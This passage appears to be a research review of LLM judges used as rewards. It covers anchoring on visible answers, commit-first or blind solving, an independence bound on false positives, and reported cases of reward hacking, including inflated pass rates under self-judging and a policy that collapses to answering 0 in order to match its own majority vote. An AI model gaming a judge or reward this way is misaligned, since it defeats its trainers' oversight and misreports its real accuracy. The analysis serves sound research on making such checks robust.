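*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports an early test in which GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders, making 20 judgments. It called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them under the default prompt, in 6 when told to solve the question first, and in 3 when it solved the question in a separate step and was then given its own answer as a reference. When GPT-4 could see the answers while solving the question, it often repeated their exact mistake. Having the judge solve the question separately may therefore be safer than asking it to do so in the same prompt as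 the answers, although Zhou's newer judge did well with both methods.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) also supports Zhou's view that the visible answer matters more than who wrote it. Reasoning chains misled judges in similar ways whether the judge or another model had written them. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three judges on seven benchmarks, with prices that differed 10- to 17-fold between judges. What a judge saw affected the results more than which judge was used.

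Zhou's comparison may overstate the effect of anchoring. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, including its explanation. In the experiments with a Gemma policy, the blind solver had reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048 tokens. Some of the improvement in those experiments could come from having enough room to solve the problem. A cleaner test would give both judges the same token limit and require both to show their working, but let only one see the policy's answer.

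### Why solving helps in one case and may hurt in another

These findings seem to conflict with the hypothesis of Zhao and colleagues that large judges accept empty answers because they solve the problem themselves.

Solving the problem first protects the reward only if the judge's acceptance depends on the policy's answer. If the correct answer is 42 and the policy writes only "Thought process:", a judge that compares its own 42 with the reference finds a match and accepts the response, even though it contains no answer. A commit-first judge compares its own 42 with the policy's answer, finds no match, and rejects the response. When final answers have a fixed form, a program can make this comparison, so the judge cannot substitute a different one.

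Telling a judge not to solve the problem isn't a reliable substitute. General-Verifier, one of the specialised judges that Zhao and colleagues tested, is already prompted only to compare the two answers. It still accepted a blank space as a correct answer on 67% of the problems in MATH.

### Other policies and selection without training

Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge. In three of five repetitions, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two showed no inflation. Whether this kind of hacking occurs therefore seems to depend partly on chance, at least with DPO and so few rounds.

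Zhou then had Qwen3-4B grade the Gemma answers from two of the inflated runs. It accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it could see them from the start, but only 0.5% and 1.0% when it first solved the problems blind. No inflation occurred in the three repetitions that used the blind solver as the reward. One of those repetitions hadn't inflated with the ordinary judge either, so only two of them test whether the blind solver prevents inflation.

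Best-of-N selection produced the same problem without training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and hidden unit tests determined which were correct. When the model judged its own programs, selecting one from 16 instead of taking a single program raised the true pass rate only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's acceptance and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 to 0.588.

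| Judge | Gap with 16 programs | After sketching its own solution | After writing a full program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-4B | (not tested) | 0.308 | (not tested) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-14B | (not tested) | 0.225 | 0.197 |

Committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. Committing helped Qwen3-8B, but more than half of its gap remained. Two correct programs can look very different, so a judge can't grade the policy's program by whether it matches its own. It still has to decide whether the program is correct, and a persuasive program can influence that decision. The judge also had a large token allowance in this experiment, so lack of room to reason explains less of the original gap than it might in arithmetic.

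The judges' instructions also mattered a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B underrated the selected programs by 0.106 with a strict prompt and overrated them by 0.722 with a lenient one. A smaller test on 30 competition mathematics problems found a gap of 0.348 when Ministral-3-8B selected from 16 of its own answers. That figure is less certain because the policy's final answer was unreadable in 32% of cases, but a gap remained among the readable answers.

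### How accurate the judge has to be

Blind solving has a limit that follows from its acceptance rule. If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's, it can accept a wrong answer only by producing the same wrong answer. It must therefore have failed to solve the problem, which gives Zhou's independence bound:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's solving accuracy.

The accuracy in this formula has to refer to the problems that the policy gets wrong, because false positives can occur only there. Zhou's proof takes the average over those problems, but the ceiling of 0.07 seems to come from the judge's 93% accuracy on the whole test set. The reported figures allow a correction. Blind solving accepted 97% of the policy's correct answers, so the judge solved 97% of the problems that the policy got right. If those make up 20% of the set, its accuracy on the others is

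(0.93 − 0.20 × 0.97) / 0.80 = 0.92.

The correct ceiling is therefore about 0.08. This barely changes Zhou's conclusion, since the judge told to recompute had a false-positive rate of 0.719. But the distinction matters much more for a strong policy. Suppose a policy solves 90% of the problems and its judge solves 93%. If all the judge's failures fall among the problems the policy misses, the judge fails on 70% of those, and the ceiling is 0.70 rather than 0.07.

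Zhou also uses the bound to test whether a judge depends on the policy's answer. If a judge accepts only answers that match its own, a false-positive rate that exceeds the ceiling by Δ means the policy's answer supplies at least 2Δ² nats of information about the judge's answer. Zhou's excess of 0.649 gives at least 0.84 nats, or about 1.2 bits. But a judge that was only told to recompute may accept answers without solving the problem, so its high rate doesn't show that it copied the policy's errors.

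The actual rate of accepting wrong answers can be far below the ceiling. In arithmetic, two failed attempts often give different numbers, which helps explain why blind solving accepted only about 1% of wrong answers when the ceiling was 8%. The rate is closer to the ceiling when the judge shares misconceptions with the model it is judging. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of models often choose the same wrong option, which suggests that blind solving will be weaker on multiple-choice questions, even with judges from another company.

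*Verification Mirage* (2026) shows that having the judge work out its own answer first can be a weak defence. When models answered questions about medical images a second time without seeing their original answers, they corrected only 120 of 1,498 errors, or 8%. In a related measurement, 79% of the new answers were compatible with the original error. If 8% is the judge's accuracy on the policy's errors, the independence bound allows a false-positive rate of up to 92%. Hiding the original answer kept it from anchoring the models, but they still repeated their misreading of the image.

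*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a direct reply to Zhou, tests an optimiser against a judge that commits to an answer before seeing the candidate. On a task the judge couldn't solve, committing first made the outcome worse in both runs. In one run, the final answers were exactly as correct as the judge's own. According to the reply, the optimiser converges on the judge's committed answer, so committing first is an excellent defence only when that answer is right.

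If the judge commits to 56 when the correct answer is 42, it gives the full reward to a policy that writes 56 and nothing to one that writes 42, so more training strengthens the error. Over many questions, a policy that learns to match the judge will approach the judge's accuracy, even if it started out more accurate. Two runs can't show how often this happens, but the mechanism follows from the acceptance rule.

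Commit-first judging therefore gives up an important advantage of using a judge. Models can sometimes recognise a correct answer that they couldn't have found, as the solvers in Elasky and colleagues' debate experiments did, but a commit-first judge rejects any answer that differs from its own. The method suits cases where the judge is stronger than the policy on the relevant problems, as in Zhou's arithmetic tests, where the policy had to answer without reasoning. It is less useful to developers who want a weaker model to oversee a stronger one.

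### Why the policy must not control the matching answer

A match is also poor evidence if the policy can change the answer it is compared with. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a method in which the policy answers a question several times and uses its most common answer as the reference. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. This can help as long as the most common answer is right more often than a single answer, but the policy can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time.

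*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows this happening to Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps on science questions. On a question about the ingredients of a sugar solution, the policy correctly worked out that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel after deriving the correct formula. Every answer in the group was 0, so they all received the full reward.

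*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes safeguards that monitor whether correct answers are disappearing from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the policy's own distribution of answers. A judge that solves the problem blind and doesn't train with the policy may still get the answer wrong, but it avoids this particular collapse because the policy can't make the judge's answer 0 by writing 0 more often.

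### Work that has no single answer

Some tasks have many correct answers but are easy to check. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With the numbers 2, 3 and 4 and a target of 24, both 2 × 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 × 2 are correct, so requiring a match with one of them would reject correct answers. Evaluating the expression is a better check than solving the puzzle again. *RLSR* (2025) reports that, with suitable prompting, training on a model's own judgments can match formal verification on Countdown, although the policy can still hack the reward. Zhou's results don't rule this out, because they come mainly from problems where checking an answer takes much the same work as solving the problem.

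Essays and summaries have no single correct answer and are hard to check. *S2J* (2025) trains judges to answer the user's request themselves before judging, and rewards them for both the answer and the verdict. The method covers subjective tasks such as creative writing, but the policy's story shouldn't have to match the judge's, so the bound on false positives no longer applies.

The judge's own attempt could even become a new anchor. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, showing judges of news summaries a correct reference summary alongside the source undid most of the benefit of showing them the source. A reference summary includes only some of the facts in the source, so a judge may mistake a different but reasonable selection for an error. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

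Zhou suggests having judges commit to a rubric or to executable tests instead. A rubric written from the question alone already provides such a commitment, since the policy's answer can't influence the criteria. But such rubrics can leave out an essential criterion, as Yang and colleagues found in *RubricArmor*. The judge must also read the answer to decide whether it meets each criterion, so the answer's plausibility can still affect the verdict. Executable tests avoid this second problem, but only for work that a program can run.

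*Verification Mirage* proposes a more limited use of the judge's own answer. When the judge's blind answer differs from the policy's, the method looks for the smallest visual difference that would decide between them. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, it next checks only the shadow's location. It uses the disagreement only to choose what to check, so a wrong blind answer need not cause a wrong rejection. The method can't catch a mistake that both answers share.

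*J-Zero* (2026) instead trains the judge along with the policy. Some of the judge's training examples include answers below the policy's current level, and others include answers better than the policy can write in one attempt. Over ten rounds, scores rose by 9.47 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.23 on tasks without them, while two earlier self-play methods peaked in the second round. Leaving out the better answers lowered scores by 1.64 points, compared with 0.97 for leaving out the worse ones. These gains suggest that a judge can keep up with its policy without committing to an answer first. The evidence is stronger for the checkable tasks, because scores on the others have to come from people or another judge.
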